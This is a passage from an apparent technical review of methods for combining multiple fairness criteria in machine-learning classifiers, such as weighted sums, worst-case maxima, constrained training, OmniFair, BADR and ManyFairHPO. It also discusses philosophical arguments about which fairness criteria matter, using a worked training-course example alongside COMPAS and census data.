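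They also used the maximum to fine-tune finished models, first training a network for accuracy and then replacing its loss with one that includes the fairness penalty. On COMPAS, this cut the largest gap by about 40% on the training and validation data, while accuracy stayed above 60%. On the school records, it reduced the gap in positive predictive values without reducing accuracy, but the false-positive gap rose by a smaller amount. Fine-tuning saves work because a developer can apply the penalty to an existing model instead of starting again.

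### Alternating gradients and noisy gaps

Near a tie, training with a maximum tends to zigzag. In the training-course example, a step taken just below t = 0.65 lowers the selection gap but overshoots the tie. The predictive-value gap is then the largest, so the next step reverses direction. At the tie, the slopes of the two gaps are −0.17 and +0.21, so if the steps are small, about 56% of them lower the selection gap and 44% lower the predictive-value gap. With several gaps and millions of parameters, the sudden changes of direction can slow training or make it unstable.

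Mahapatra and colleagues reduce the jumps by averaging. At each step the maximum gives one term its full weight and the others a weight of zero. They replace each weight with a blend of its new value and its value at the previous step:

$$\alpha_i^{\text{new}}=s\,\alpha_i^{\text{old}}+(1-s)\,\alpha_i$$

They tried values of s from 0.1 to 0.9, where a higher s means smoother changes. In the example, this would bring the weights close to 0.56 and 0.44. Smooth approximations to the maximum have a similar effect.

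An ordinary weighted sum with these weights would not lead to the same model. The sum has zero slope at t = 0.65, but because the predictive-value gap is concave, the sum is highest there and training would move away from that point. The blended weights lead to this model only because they keep shifting towards whichever gap is larger.

Noise creates a different difficulty. The largest of several noisy estimates is on average too high, because the maximum favours whichever gap chance has inflated. If two gaps are truly equal and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the larger estimate exceeds the true value on average by

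$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}$$

At t = 0.65, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard deviations are about 0.021 for the selection gap and 0.036 for the predictive-value gap. The measured maximum then averages about 0.256 instead of 0.24. In a mini-batch with 32 people from each group, it would average roughly 0.33. This bias grows with the number of criteria. When the gaps are tied and equally noisy, it is about 0.85 standard deviations for three gaps and 1.42 for eight. A sum does not have this bias unless some gaps are close to zero, where taking the absolute value inflates them.

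The bias affects audits as well as training. If two gaps are both exactly at the tolerance, each has an even chance of being measured above it, so a test of the larger measurement fails the model three times in four.

During training, noise also affects which gap each update targets. Suppose one gap is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another is 0.15 but involves a small group, so its standard deviation is 0.125. The smaller gap will look larger in about 35% of batches, and those updates will target it instead. Some of this switching is useful because it spreads updates over gaps that are nearly tied, but the noisiest gap is targeted more often than its size justifies. Larger batches reduce this problem, as does choosing the largest gap from averages over many batches.

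### Maxima over groups instead of criteria

Another approach takes the maximum over groups. If r_g(f) is the model's average loss for group g, minimax group fairness chooses the model that minimises

$$\max_g\; r_g(f)$$

This formula measures how badly the model serves the worst-served group. It has no term for the gaps between groups, so its value does not depend on how much better the other groups do.

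In the training-course example, take the loss to be the share of wrong decisions. A's rule is fixed and has an error of 0.20. B's error is 0.20 under M1 and 0.11 under M2. The maximum is 0.20 under both M1 and M2 because, as with group C, the largest term cannot fall. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro address this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) by also requiring the chosen model to be Pareto optimal across groups. That selects M2, which makes fewer mistakes about B and no more about A.

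A penalty on the gap between the groups' errors would instead select M1, which makes the errors equal. This choice would raise the number of mistakes about B from 110 to 200 without helping anyone in A. Minimax fairness never requires this. Any model with equal losses in all groups has a common loss at least as high as the minimax value, so the minimax model serves every group at least as well as the equal-loss model does. A developer who insisted on equality could always start from the minimax model and worsen the results of the better-served groups until all groups had equal losses.

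But a group's overall error can be low even when the rule wrongly rejects many of its members. M2 has a low error in B mainly because 80% of that group would drop out and the rule rejects nearly all of those people. It still rejects 40% of the people in B who would have finished. A developer who cares about them could use the false negative rate as each group's loss. The minimax choice would then be M1, which has a rate of 0.20 in both groups, while M2 has 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B.

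The maximum over groups is also easier to handle mathematically. Each group's loss is an average over a fixed set of people, so randomising between models makes the Pareto front convex, and a weighted sum of the group losses can reach every Pareto-optimal combination. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* also finds this for the fronts it studies. The advantage of minimising the maximum here is that it finds the weights that make the worst group's loss as small as possible. When predictive value is among the criteria, suitable weights may not exist.

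With more than two groups, a penalty that combines several criteria may take the maximum over groups as well as criteria, as the general version of Gultchin and colleagues' penalty does. With five groups and four rates, it compares 20 numbers, and the largest will often come from the smallest group, because that group's rates are the noisiest.

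## Constraints, adaptive weights and intermediate penalties

The weighted sum and the worst-case maximum chose different rules in the training-course example, but each can be written in terms of the other. For any set of gaps,

$$\max_i\Delta_i(f)=\max_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\ \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i(f)$$

A weighted average of the gaps can't exceed the largest gap, and it equals the largest gap when all the weight is on it. Minimising the maximum therefore means minimising a weighted average whose weights an opponent picks after seeing the model.

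The order of moves affects the result. If the opponent had to commit to its weights first, its best choice in the example would be 0.64 on the selection gap and 0.36 on the predictive-value gap. M1, the lenient rule, and M2, the strict one, would then both total 0.223, and every mixture of them would total more. When the opponent moves second, the lowest total the developer can achieve is 0.240, at t = 0.65, where t is the probability of judging a member of group B by M1. Optimisation researchers call the difference between these two totals a duality gap. It is normally zero when the fairness gaps and the set of models are convex, but the predictive-value gap is concave in t.

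Tossing one coin for each year's intake would remove the difference only in expectation. If the coin picks M1 with probability 0.74, the expected selection gap and the expected predictive-value gap are both 0.223. But the largest gap in any actual year is either 0.30 or 0.35, both worse than 0.24.

### Constrained training as a game

A developer who knows what size of gap is acceptable can set a tolerance τᵢ for each criterion and look for the most accurate model that meets them all. The usual method attaches a multiplier λᵢ, a price of zero or more, to each constraint:

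$$L(f,\lambda)=\text{error}(f)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\Delta_i(f)-\tau_i)$$

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) treats this as a game between two players. One picks a classifier to minimise L, and the other picks multipliers to maximise it. In each round, the multipliers grow exponentially with the violations so far, and the first player picks the best classifier for those multipliers. This takes one call to an ordinary learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. The average of the players' choices over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, so the method returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each person.

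The algorithm needs a cap B on the total of the multipliers. The best reply to any given model is then easy to find:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i\le B}\ \sum_i\lambda_i(\Delta_i-\tau_i)=B\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \max_i(\Delta_i-\tau_i)\Big)$$

If the model meets every tolerance, all the multipliers should be zero. Otherwise, all of B should go to the constraint that the model violates most. The developer is therefore minimising the error plus B times the largest excess over a tolerance, even though L is written as a weighted sum.

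In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) use this property on a problem with far too many constraints to add up. On the COMPAS data, they found a classifier whose selection gap rose from at most 0.02 to at least 0.2 when they reweighted the people, although the reweighting hardly changed the distribution of any single feature. They therefore require a small gap under every possible reweighting. Even after rounding, the number of reweightings grows exponentially with the number of people, but the multiplier player needs only the worst one, which a series of linear programs can find approximately.

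A high cap makes training slower. *FIFA* (2022) combines the reductions method with a different training loss and proves that its version needs at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds, where K is the number of constraints, ρ limits the size of any violation and ν is the permitted distance from equilibrium. Doubling B quadruples this bound, while going from 8 constraints to 16 raises it by only 29%. With few constraints, the developer can instead try a grid of multipliers and keep a single classifier that doesn't randomise.

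The reductions method covers selection rates and error rates but not predictive parity, because its guarantee requires the signed gap of a mixture of classifiers to equal the average of the individual classifiers' gaps.

### How large the penalty has to be

Write vᵢ for the excess max(0, Δᵢ − τᵢ), and e\* for the lowest error of any model that meets all the tolerances. Suppose there are multipliers λᵢ\* for which no model brings L below e\*. (On a convex problem there normally are, if some model meets the tolerances with room to spare.) Then for every model f,

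$$e^*\;\le\;\text{error}(f)+\sum_i\lambda_i^*v_i\;\le\;\text{error}(f)+\Big(\max_i\lambda_i^*\Big)\sum_i v_i$$

$$e^*\;\le\;\text{error}(f)+\sum_i\lambda_i^*v_i\;\le\;\text{error}(f)+\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^*\Big)\max_i v_i$$

A developer who penalises the sum of the excesses therefore needs a coefficient above the largest multiplier, while one who penalises only the largest excess needs a coefficient above the sum of the multipliers. Above these thresholds the penalty is exact, meaning that any model that breaks a tolerance scores worse than the best model that meets every tolerance.

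The maximum needs a larger coefficient than the sum because lowering it can require reducing several gaps at once. Suppose two gaps exceed their tolerances by the same amount, and reducing either by 0.01 adds 0.003 to the error. Under the sum, reducing either gap improves the objective once the coefficient exceeds 0.3. Under the maximum, both gaps must shrink by 0.01 to lower the penalty by 0.01. This adds 0.006 to the error, so the coefficient has to exceed 0.6.

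In the training-course example, suppose the tolerances are 0.28 for selection and 0.20 for predictive value. Every mixture with t between 0.41 and 0.48 meets both, and neither pure rule does. With a plain penalty on the selection gap, the optimum jumps from M2 to M1 as the coefficient passes 0.26. If only the excess over the tolerance is penalised, the optimum stays at t = 0.41 for any coefficient above 0.26, because the selection gap is then within its tolerance and the penalty is zero. If the excess is squared, the penalty is almost flat near the tolerance, so the selection gap always ends up slightly over it, by about 0.013 with a coefficient of 10.

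### Tolerances that no model can meet

If no model meets the tolerances, uncapped multipliers grow without limit. If their total is capped at B, training settles on a model that breaks at least one tolerance, and the total stays at B. Together, these signs suggest that the tolerances conflict or that B is too low.

The earlier tolerances of 0.20 for selection, 0.10 for error rates and 0.05 for predictive value conflict in this way, since the selection gap needs t to be at least 0.88 and the predictive-value gap needs it to be at most 0.09. With a large coefficient, the two kinds of penalty share out the failure differently:

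| Excess over tolerance | Lowest sum of excesses (t = 0.09) | Lowest maximum excess (t = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| Error rates | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Predictive value | 0 | 0.097 |
| Total | 0.218 | 0.232 |

Minimizing the sum meets one tolerance exactly but violates the others, whereas minimizing the maximum meets none but keeps every excess below 0.10. The sum's solution is also fragile, because t = 0.50 has a total of 0.219 and would meet the error-rate tolerance instead.

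### OmniFair: one multiplier at a time

*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the multipliers without a game. It maximises accuracy plus the sum of the signed gaps, each weighted by its constraint's multiplier. It writes every gap in terms of which predictions are correct, so the objective becomes a weighted accuracy, which any learning algorithm that accepts weights on its training examples can maximise.

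In the training-course example, a multiplier of 0.1 on the selection gap makes a correct prediction count 1.2 for a future finisher in B and 0.8 for a future dropout there. In A the weights are reversed. These weights push the learner to select more people from B and fewer from A.

For predictive parity, the example weights depend on how many people the model selects, which is unknown until training ends. OmniFair therefore raises the multiplier in steps of about 0.001 and calculates each step's weights from the previous step's model. This is an approximation, but it allows OmniFair to handle predictive parity, which the reductions method cannot.

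Finding the right multiplier is quick for a single constraint. Let a be the accuracy and d the signed gap of the best model for λ, and a′ and d′ those of the best model for a larger λ′. Each model is best for its own multiplier, so

$$a+\lambda d\ge a'+\lambda d',\qquad a'+\lambda' d'\ge a+\lambda' d$$

Adding these gives (λ′ − λ)(d′ − d) ≥ 0. Raising the multiplier can therefore move the signed gap in only one direction, so a binary search finds the smallest multiplier that meets the tolerance.

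With several constraints, this holds for each gap and its own multiplier while the other multipliers stay fixed, but changing one multiplier can move the other gaps in either direction. OmniFair starts with every multiplier at zero, finds the most violated constraint, tunes its multiplier until the constraint holds, and repeats. On COMPAS, Zhang and colleagues required selection gaps of at most 0.03 between African American and white defendants and between African American and Hispanic defendants. The search took two steps, setting one multiplier to 0.06 and then the other to 0.18.

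Zhang and colleagues can't prove that the search always ends, so it stops after five rounds per constraint. They report that it still finds acceptable models more often than a grid search does. But OmniFair minimises a weighted sum in each round, so it can fail when there is a dent in the front. With tolerances of 0.28 and 0.20 in the training-course example, it would start at M2 and raise the selection multiplier until the choice jumped to M1. M1 breaks the predictive-value tolerance, so OmniFair would then raise the predictive-value multiplier, which would bring back M2. After ten rounds it would report finding no acceptable model, although every t from 0.41 to 0.48 is acceptable.

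### Two hard constraints at once

Khatti and colleagues avoid multiplier tuning by giving the constraints directly to a solver built for constrained problems. They argue that penalties are harder to control, and in their tests on the law-school data a stronger penalty sometimes left a larger gap. OmniFair's two inequalities rule this out if training finds the true minimum each time, so the optimiser is probably the cause. The problem is still a practical reason to prefer constraints, since few developers can be sure of reaching the minimum.

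They tested two constraints together, one requiring the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 of the higher one and the other a ratio constraint they call equal impact. On the Adult census data, accuracy fell to 75.7%, close to that of a constant prediction. On the law-school data, accuracy was 90.1% with both constraints, the same as with the selection constraint alone.

The law-school result is weak evidence about conflicting criteria, because a model trained under either constraint already met the other. Even without constraints, the ratio of selection rates there was between 0.7 and 0.8, so there was little to correct. On the Adult data that ratio was between 0.3 and 0.4, and imposing either constraint alone left the other clearly violated. Small differences in these accuracies are also unreliable. The law-school model with only the equal-impact constraint was less accurate (89.9%)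 than the model with both, although adding a constraint can't improve the best achievable value of the training objective.

### Penalties between the sum and the maximum

Some penalties pay attention to every gap but more attention to the larger ones. The p-norm is

$$\|\Delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The p-norm of the gaps equals their equal-weight sum at p = 1 and approaches their maximum as p grows. If the largest of k gaps is M, the norm lies between M and k^(1/p)·M. For three gaps, the upper limit is 1.73M at p = 2 and 1.09M at p = 13.

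The gradient is a weighted sum of the gaps' gradients, with weights proportional to Δᵢ^(p−1). At p = 2, a gap of 0.30 has three times the weight of a gap of 0.10, and at p = 4 it has 27 times the weight. Squaring the gaps and adding them gives the same choice as p = 2 when the error term is left out, as it is here:

| Penalty | Choice of t | Largest gap | Total of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 1 (M1) | 0.300 | 0.48 |
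| Squares (p = 2) | 0.73 | 0.256 | 0.54 |
| p = 4 | 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.56 |
| p = 8 | 0.63 | 0.243 | 0.55 |
| Maximum | 0.65 | 0.240 | 0.55 |

Squaring the gaps already produces a compromise, but a weak one, since the total at t = 0.73 is only 3% lower than at M1. As p rises, the largest gap shrinks steadily, but t falls below 0.65 and then rises again. This happens because the predictive-value gap changes faster with t than the other large gap near the tie, and a high but finite p still gives both substantial weight.

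Log-sum-exp is a smooth stand-in for the maximum:

$$\text{LSE}_\beta(\Delta)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta\Delta_i},\qquad M\;\le\;\text{LSE}_\beta(\Delta)\;\le\;M+\frac{\log k}{\beta}$$

The bounds hold because the sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term, e^(βM), and at most k times that term. With three gaps, β must be at least 110 to keep the approximation within 0.01.

The gradient here has weights proportional to e^(βΔᵢ), which add up to 1. At β = 110, a gap 0.02 larger than another gets nine times the weight, so training can still switch abruptly between two nearly equal gaps. At β = 10, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. A loose approximation may be good enough, since β = 10 already gives t = 0.64 in the example, despite an error of up to 0.11. At β = 1, the weights are nearly equal and M1 is chosen again. The right β, unlike the right p, depends on the units, so a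 developer who switches from fractions to percentage points has to divide β by 100.

*Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) smooths a maximum over racial groups with a different formula, the average of the terms weighted by e^(βxᵢ), with β set to 8. This average never exceeds the maximum, whereas log-sum-exp never falls below it. If all the terms were below 0.05, the largest would get at most 1.5 times the weight of the smallest, so the result would be close to an ordinary mean. Once a term is more than 1/β below the weighted average, increasing it lowers the penalty, which can lead training to widen a small gap.

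### Directions that reduce every loss

The common-descent method that Padh and colleagues use avoids fixed weights by choosing new ones at every step. It looks for non-negative weights α that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|^2$$

Here ℓᵢ is the i-th objective, which may be the error or a fairness loss. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every objective.

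Suppose a model has two parameters, and two losses have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The gradients sum to (3, 2), and a step against this sum lowers the first loss at a rate of 14 but raises the second at a rate of 1. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is (0, 1), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and a step against it lowers both losses at a rate of 1.

If the shortest combination is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order, and training stops. The method therefore can't choose between Pareto-optimal models. In the training-course example, raising t lowers two gaps and raises the third, so common descent would stay at whatever t it started from. Padh and colleagues save the undominated models from the epochs of a single training run and afterwards pick the one closest to the ideal point on validation data.

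They compared this with a plain, unweighted sum of the losses, measuring each set of models by its hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the models dominate up to a fixed reference point. Both methods tried to achieve demographic parity for race and gender together:

| Hypervolume | Common descent | Sum of losses | No fairness terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Adult | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

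The large difference on the Adult data is weaker evidence against sums than it looks. The sum did no better there than a model with no fairness terms, so its fairness losses probably had little influence on training, and better weights might have fixed this. Hypervolume also rewards variety, and on COMPAS the common-descent models were much more spread out. Parity for race and parity for gender also need not conflict. Liu and Vicente looked for a trade-off between them on the Adult data and found none.

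Padh and colleagues also trained one network for both demographic parity and equal true positive rates. On the Adult data and a dataset of celebrity photo attributes, it was more accurate and fairer than methods that each targeted one criterion. On COMPAS, it equalized true positive rates well but selection rates poorly, which Padh and colleagues attribute to the difference in base rates between groups.

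### BADR: learning the weights of groups

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, worry that a fairness penalty can make one group's results worse without helping anybody else, as M1 does in the training-course example. Their method, BADR, rules this out by solving one problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\ \text{Unfairness}(f_w)\qquad\text{where } f_w \text{ minimises } \sum_g w_g\,r_g(f)$$

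The inner problem minimizes a weighted sum of r_g, the average loss for each group g, so with convex losses and positive weights its solution is Pareto optimal across groups. The outer problem adjusts the weights to reduce a fairness metric the developer chooses. At every step, the algorithm updates the model, an estimate of how changing the weights would affect the metric, and the weights themselves, so it doesn't wait for the inner training to finish before adjusting the weights.

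Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 102 subsets of American census data, with men and women as the groups. They measured unfairness with an individual fairness metric, which compares the predictions for people with similar outcomes in different groups. BADR's average unfairness on test data was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for four other ways of weighting groups, including minimax fairness. Accuracy was between 75.9% and 76.4% for every method. The other four methods are also limited to models that are Pareto optimal across groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether BADR reduces unfairness more than an ordinary penalty would.

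That restriction can rule out a criterion altogether. In the training-course example, A's rule is fixed and M2 makes the fewest mistakes about B, so M2 solves the inner problem for any positive weight on B. BADR would return M2 even if the developer set it to minimise the error-rate gap, although M1 closes that gap completely. BADR's outer problem also takes only one metric, so a developer with several criteria would still have to combine them by a sum, a maximum or something in between.

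### Mapping the front before choosing

With either weights or tolerances, the developer has to state preferences before seeing what is possible. The alternative is to map the Pareto front first. Liu and Vicente do this by keeping a list of up to 1,500 models, repeatedly applying common-descent steps with random batches to each model and deleting the dominated ones. They compared this method with solving a constrained problem at many tolerances, after deleting the 70% to 80% of constrained solutions that other solutions dominated. The constrained method gave slightly better individual models, while common descent covered the front more evenly and took less computing time.

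They also mapped error, the selection gap and the gap in false negative rates on COMPAS, and concluded that the two fairness measures do not conflict, apart from a small trade-off at medium accuracy. Part of their evidence is that one low-accuracy model minimises both gaps. A model that gives everybody the same label would also do that, so this result tells us little about useful models.

Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, involve stakeholders in choosing a model. ManyFairHPO, their framework, varies a model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for undominated models on five objectives. These are the F1 score, which measures predictive performance, and four fairness metrics: the selection gap, the gap in true positive rates, the average error-rate gap, and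 a measure meant to reflect whether similar individuals get the same label. The stakeholders discuss the conflicts and set weights only after this search.

Optimizing all five objectives together seems to lose little. Across datasets and model types, the hypervolume for performance and each fairness metric had a correlation of 0.991 with the hypervolume from a separate search on just those two objectives, though a small, consistent loss could still produce a correlation this high. For demographic parity, ManyFairHPO also dominated the reductions method in most trials in 9 of 12 cases. For equalized odds, Robertson and colleagues report 7 of 12, though their table shows 8. The setup gave ManyFairHPO an advantage, because they applied the reductions method only to the most accurate settings, while ManyFairHPO could search all of them.

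To measure the conflict between two metrics, they optimise for one and calculate how much hypervolume this loses on the other. The result depends heavily on the data. With random forests on the law-school data, the individual measure conflicted with all three group metrics, but the group metrics did not conflict with one another. On COMPAS, a few losses were negative, meaning a search for one metric found better values of another than a direct search had, so the direct searches must have missed some good models.

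In a case study on the law-school data, an imaginary university and its diversity committee start with equal weights on performance and the selection gap. They compare two models from the front. The first treats groups more equally and accepts 13% of Black applicants, while the second treats individuals more consistently and accepts 8%. The first also accepts more unqualified Black applicants, and both parties worry that these students would struggle, which would reinforce prejudice. They therefore change the weights to 0.5 on performance, 0.2 on the selection gap and 0.3 on the individual measure.

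The figures behind this decision are inconsistent. Only 1% of Black applicants in the data count as qualified, yet the second model supposedly rejects 3% more qualified Black applicants than the first. If the 1% figure is right, nearly all the Black applicants either model accepts are unqualified by this standard, so the worry applies to both models.

ManyFairHPO's last step also brings back a limitation of weighted sums. It picks the model with the lowest sum, so it can't select a model in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, even when the search has found that model and the stakeholders have seen it. Robertson and colleagues say that a more complex function could replace the sum. A weighted maximum would work, and so would letting the stakeholders choose a model from the plot.

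## What each way of combining assumes about fairness

Stakeholders who pick a model from a plot can see that they are choosing between groups of people. That choice is harder to see when the model is picked by minimising a formula. In the training-course example, switching from the strict rule for group B (M2) to the lenient one (M1) gives places to 40 more people who will finish and 130 more who will drop out. The selection and error-rate gaps shrink by 0.37 in total, and the predictive-value gap grows by 0.30. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether gains on some criteria can make up for a loss on another.

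### Compensation between criteria

In a weighted sum, a reduction in one gap can always make up for a rise in another, at a rate the weights fix in advance. With the worst-case maximum, no reduction elsewhere can make up for a rise in the largest gap. Let t be the probability of judging a member of B by M1. At t = 0.65, the selection and predictive-value gaps are both 0.24. Raising t to 0.75 would cut the selection and error-rate gaps by 0.037 in total and add 0.020 to the predictive-value gap. This would lower the equal-weight sum but raise the maximum, so only a developer minimising the sum would make the change.

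Refusing to trade one criterion against another assumes that equal numbers on different criteria are equally bad. At t = 0.65, closing the selection gap would take 240 more offers to people in B. Closing the predictive-value gap would mean selecting 62 people who would finish in place of 62 of the future dropouts among the 260 selected. We cannot establish from the arithmetic that these two shortfalls are equally serious.

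To use a weighted sum, a developer only has to judge how bad one more point on each criterion would be. Using a maximum means comparing the levels of the penalties, so the developer also has to decide where zero lies on each criterion. For example, leaving out of the penalty the part of the selection gap that no mixture of M1 and M2 can remove changes the choice under the maximum, as shown earlier, but not under the sum.

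John Rawls argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. His argument fits a maximum over groups of people, but not necessarily a maximum over fairness criteria, because the people affected by the largest penalty need not be the worst off.

### Champion's argument and the two formulas

In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Champion asks what could justify one way of optimising several goals over another. Champion distinguishes two kinds of search. A "biased" search uses priorities, such as weights or tolerances, to head for one solution. An "unbiased" search maps the Pareto front without priorities and leaves the choice of solution until afterwards. Champion argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal models, so other values have to justify the choice between them, and discusses three: precise control over the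 trade-off, computing time, and the ability to adapt as new data arrive.

The weighted sum and the Chebyshev maximum are both biased searches in this classification, but the argument can still be used to compare them. Its premise, that the result is Pareto optimal, holds for a sum with positive weights but for a maximum only if the developer adds a tie-break. Without one, minimising the largest gap can leave a smaller gap wider than necessary. Champion suggests that Pareto optimality matters morally because developers owe due consideration to the people they judge and may breach that duty by accepting an avoidable loss, which would make the tie-break a moral requirement.

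Champion also writes that stochastic optimisers reliably find the global optimum even of non-convex functions. This claim is too strong for ordinary training. In the example, gradient descent on the equal-weight sum can stop at M2 although M1 has the lower total. The premise still holds because M2 is Pareto optimal, but the weights no longer determine the result.

Every t in the example is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer the sum or the maximum, but Champion's three values favour the maximum. As the weight on predictive value changes, the maximum's choice moves gradually, while the sum's jumps between M1 and M2. Slight changes in the rates from new data also move the maximum's choice only slightly, but they can add or remove 170 offers in B when the sum is used near its switching point. Both methods take one training run per set of weights.

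However, these values concern only how well a method carries out the developer's preferences. The developer still needs a moral argument for whether gains on other criteria should make up for a loss on one. For people who cannot state their preferences, Champion recommends mapping the front and looking for "knees", points where a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. This would not help here, because the front has no knee between M1 and M2.

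### Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

Some critics object that a combined penalty may include criteria that have nothing to do with fairness. Much of this debate concerns calibration and related criteria. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) reviews the moral arguments. Deborah Hellman holds that equal predictive accuracy bears mainly on what a decision-maker should believe, while unequal error rates can reveal unfair action, such as a court giving less weight to wrongly punishing members of one group.

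Brian Hedden defends the opposite view with a thought experiment. Everyone carries a coin with a known bias, and a predictor uses that bias as the person's chance of heads. If two rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the predictor's error rates will differ between the rooms, although it has treated nobody unfairly. The training-course example works the same way if each person's calibrated score is treated as the bias of their coin. Selecting everyone whose chance of finishing is above 0.4 gives A's rule in group A and M2 in group B. M2 would then be fair, even though it turns away future finishers in B twice as often as A's rule does in A.

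Loi and Heitz accept that this shows equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every possible situation, but they point out that Hellman does not claim they are. Real applicants also have no coin, and if the developer's data describe people in B poorly, some of those scored 0.235 would score far higher with better data, and the gap in error rates is a sign of the poor data.

Loi and Heitz argue that whether uncalibrated scores are unfair depends on the case. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which normally requires that a practice leave members of a socially salient group worse off relative to others. In the case they consider unfair, a recommendation system gives people scores that are not calibrated between groups, and one group is worse off in expectation as a result. In the case they do not consider unfair, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but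 error rates are equal and neither group is worse off.

The same test can guide the weight on predictive value in the training-course example. Suppose people give up a job when they get a place because they take the offer as a sign that they will finish. Under M1, 80% of those selected in A finish, compared with 50% in B, so the gap harms people in B. If people lose nothing by dropping out, the gap mainly harms the course provider.

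A developer who concludes that a criterion is irrelevant can give it a weight of zero, so the objection applies to choosing criteria carelessly, not to combining them. Doubt about whether a criterion matters is harder to handle. A developer who thinks predictive parity has a 50% chance of mattering might halve its weight, but both formulas would then pick M1, as they would without the criterion.

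### When one criterion fits the case

In bail decisions, a false positive can lead to the detention of someone who would not have reoffended, so it seems wrong to let better predictive values compensate for it. If the higher-risk label had always led to detention in the COMPAS data, giving black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants would have spared 384 black defendants who did not reoffend from detention.

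But labelling 318 more white defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk would also close that gap. A penalty on the gap alone does not distinguish the two remedies. The developer still needs a second objective, such as the total number of wrongful detentions, so the problem again has several objectives.

The objection is stronger as an argument for giving one criterion priority over the others. A developer can set a hard limit on wrongful detentions in every group and combine the remaining criteria only among models that meet it, so that improving on those criteria can't make up for exceeding the limit.

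### What a single score hides

M1 has a total of 0.48 and M2 a total of 0.55. M1's remaining harm falls largely on 160 people in B who start a course and drop out, while M2's falls largely on 80 people in B who would have finished but never get a place. The totals don't show this difference. The largest gap is no more informative, because it leaves out everyone affected by the other gaps.

Some harms don't show up even in the separate gaps. Champion cites work by Michael Kearns and colleagues on "fairness gerrymandering", in which apparent equality for one subgroup comes at another's expense. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply to a firm, which selects all the black men and white women and nobody else. Both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 50%, so both gaps are zero, and so are their sum and their maximum.

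Publishing every gap next to the combined score answers the first problem. The second requires measuring more groups, and small groups give noisy estimates.

Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer to compare real costs and benefits directly. In the example, M1 admits 40 more finishers and 130 more dropouts than M2, so it is better if turning away a future finisher is more than 3.25 times as bad as admitting a future dropout. That ratio is easier to discuss than a weight on a gap. The comparison is still a weighted sum, though, and it counts a harm the same whichever group it falls on. Someone who objects to unequal treatment as such would have to add a term for it.

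### How a single criterion permits cherry-picking

A developer who has to satisfy only one criterion can choose the one the model already meets. Northpointe, for example, could defend COMPAS by citing predictive parity, even though its error rates differed widely between groups. As shown earlier, a developer could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity exactly and still have an error-rate gap of 0.36. Adding criteria makes it harder to meet them all while leaving other disparities in place, but the finite-checklist theorem means that no finite list rules this out completely.

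Dai and Xiao argue that a metric becomes unreliable once it is the only target, because the model learns shortcuts that improve the metric without improving what it is meant to measure. They also expect conflicting objectives to act as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one example, a network trained to label images and estimate depth improved when a special method resolved conflicts between the two tasks' gradients. This supports resolving conflicts that already exist, but doesn't show that adding them helps, and neither task is a fairness criterion.

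Their moral argument is that each metric represents a view of fairness some people hold. It follows Isaiah Berlin, who thought genuine human values can be irreconcilable, and it does not depend on this evidence.

When criteria are combined, developers can cherry-pick the weights instead of the criterion. A developer who prefers M2 for its accuracy can set the weight on predictive value to 1.24 instead of 1.23 and present M2 as the result of a balanced formula. Fixing the weights before seeing the models would prevent this.

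### Stakeholders and averaged weights

One way to set the weights fairly is to ask the people affected. The eight-metric framework described earlier assigned preferences to imagined stakeholders, and ManyFairHPO let an imagined committee revise its weights after seeing the models. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) reports on feedback from actual lay users. Aggregating their feedback blended different views of fairness, and some participants' feedback made measured fairness worse. The researchers considered leaving out bad feedback but noted that what counts as bad depends on the chosen metric. Filtering would therefore return the decision to whoever chose the metric.

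Averaging weights also does not average outcomes. Suppose one stakeholder gives predictive value a weight of 0.5, another gives it 1.9, and both give the other two gaps a weight of 1. The average weight on predictive value is 1.2, so the weighted sum picks M1, the first stakeholder's preferred rule. If the second stakeholder says 2 instead of 1.9, the average is 1.25 and the sum picks M2, so a small exaggeration can change which rule is picked. Under the maximum, the same change only moves t from 0.54 to 0.52.

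### Complaints and the incompatibility graph

In *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues propose letting complaints guide the choice among criteria after deployment. They draw a graph with a point for each criterion and a line between any two that cannot both hold. Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity are compatible in pairs but generally not all together. To represent such a three-way conflict, the graph needs a point for the first two criteria combined, with a line to predictive parity.

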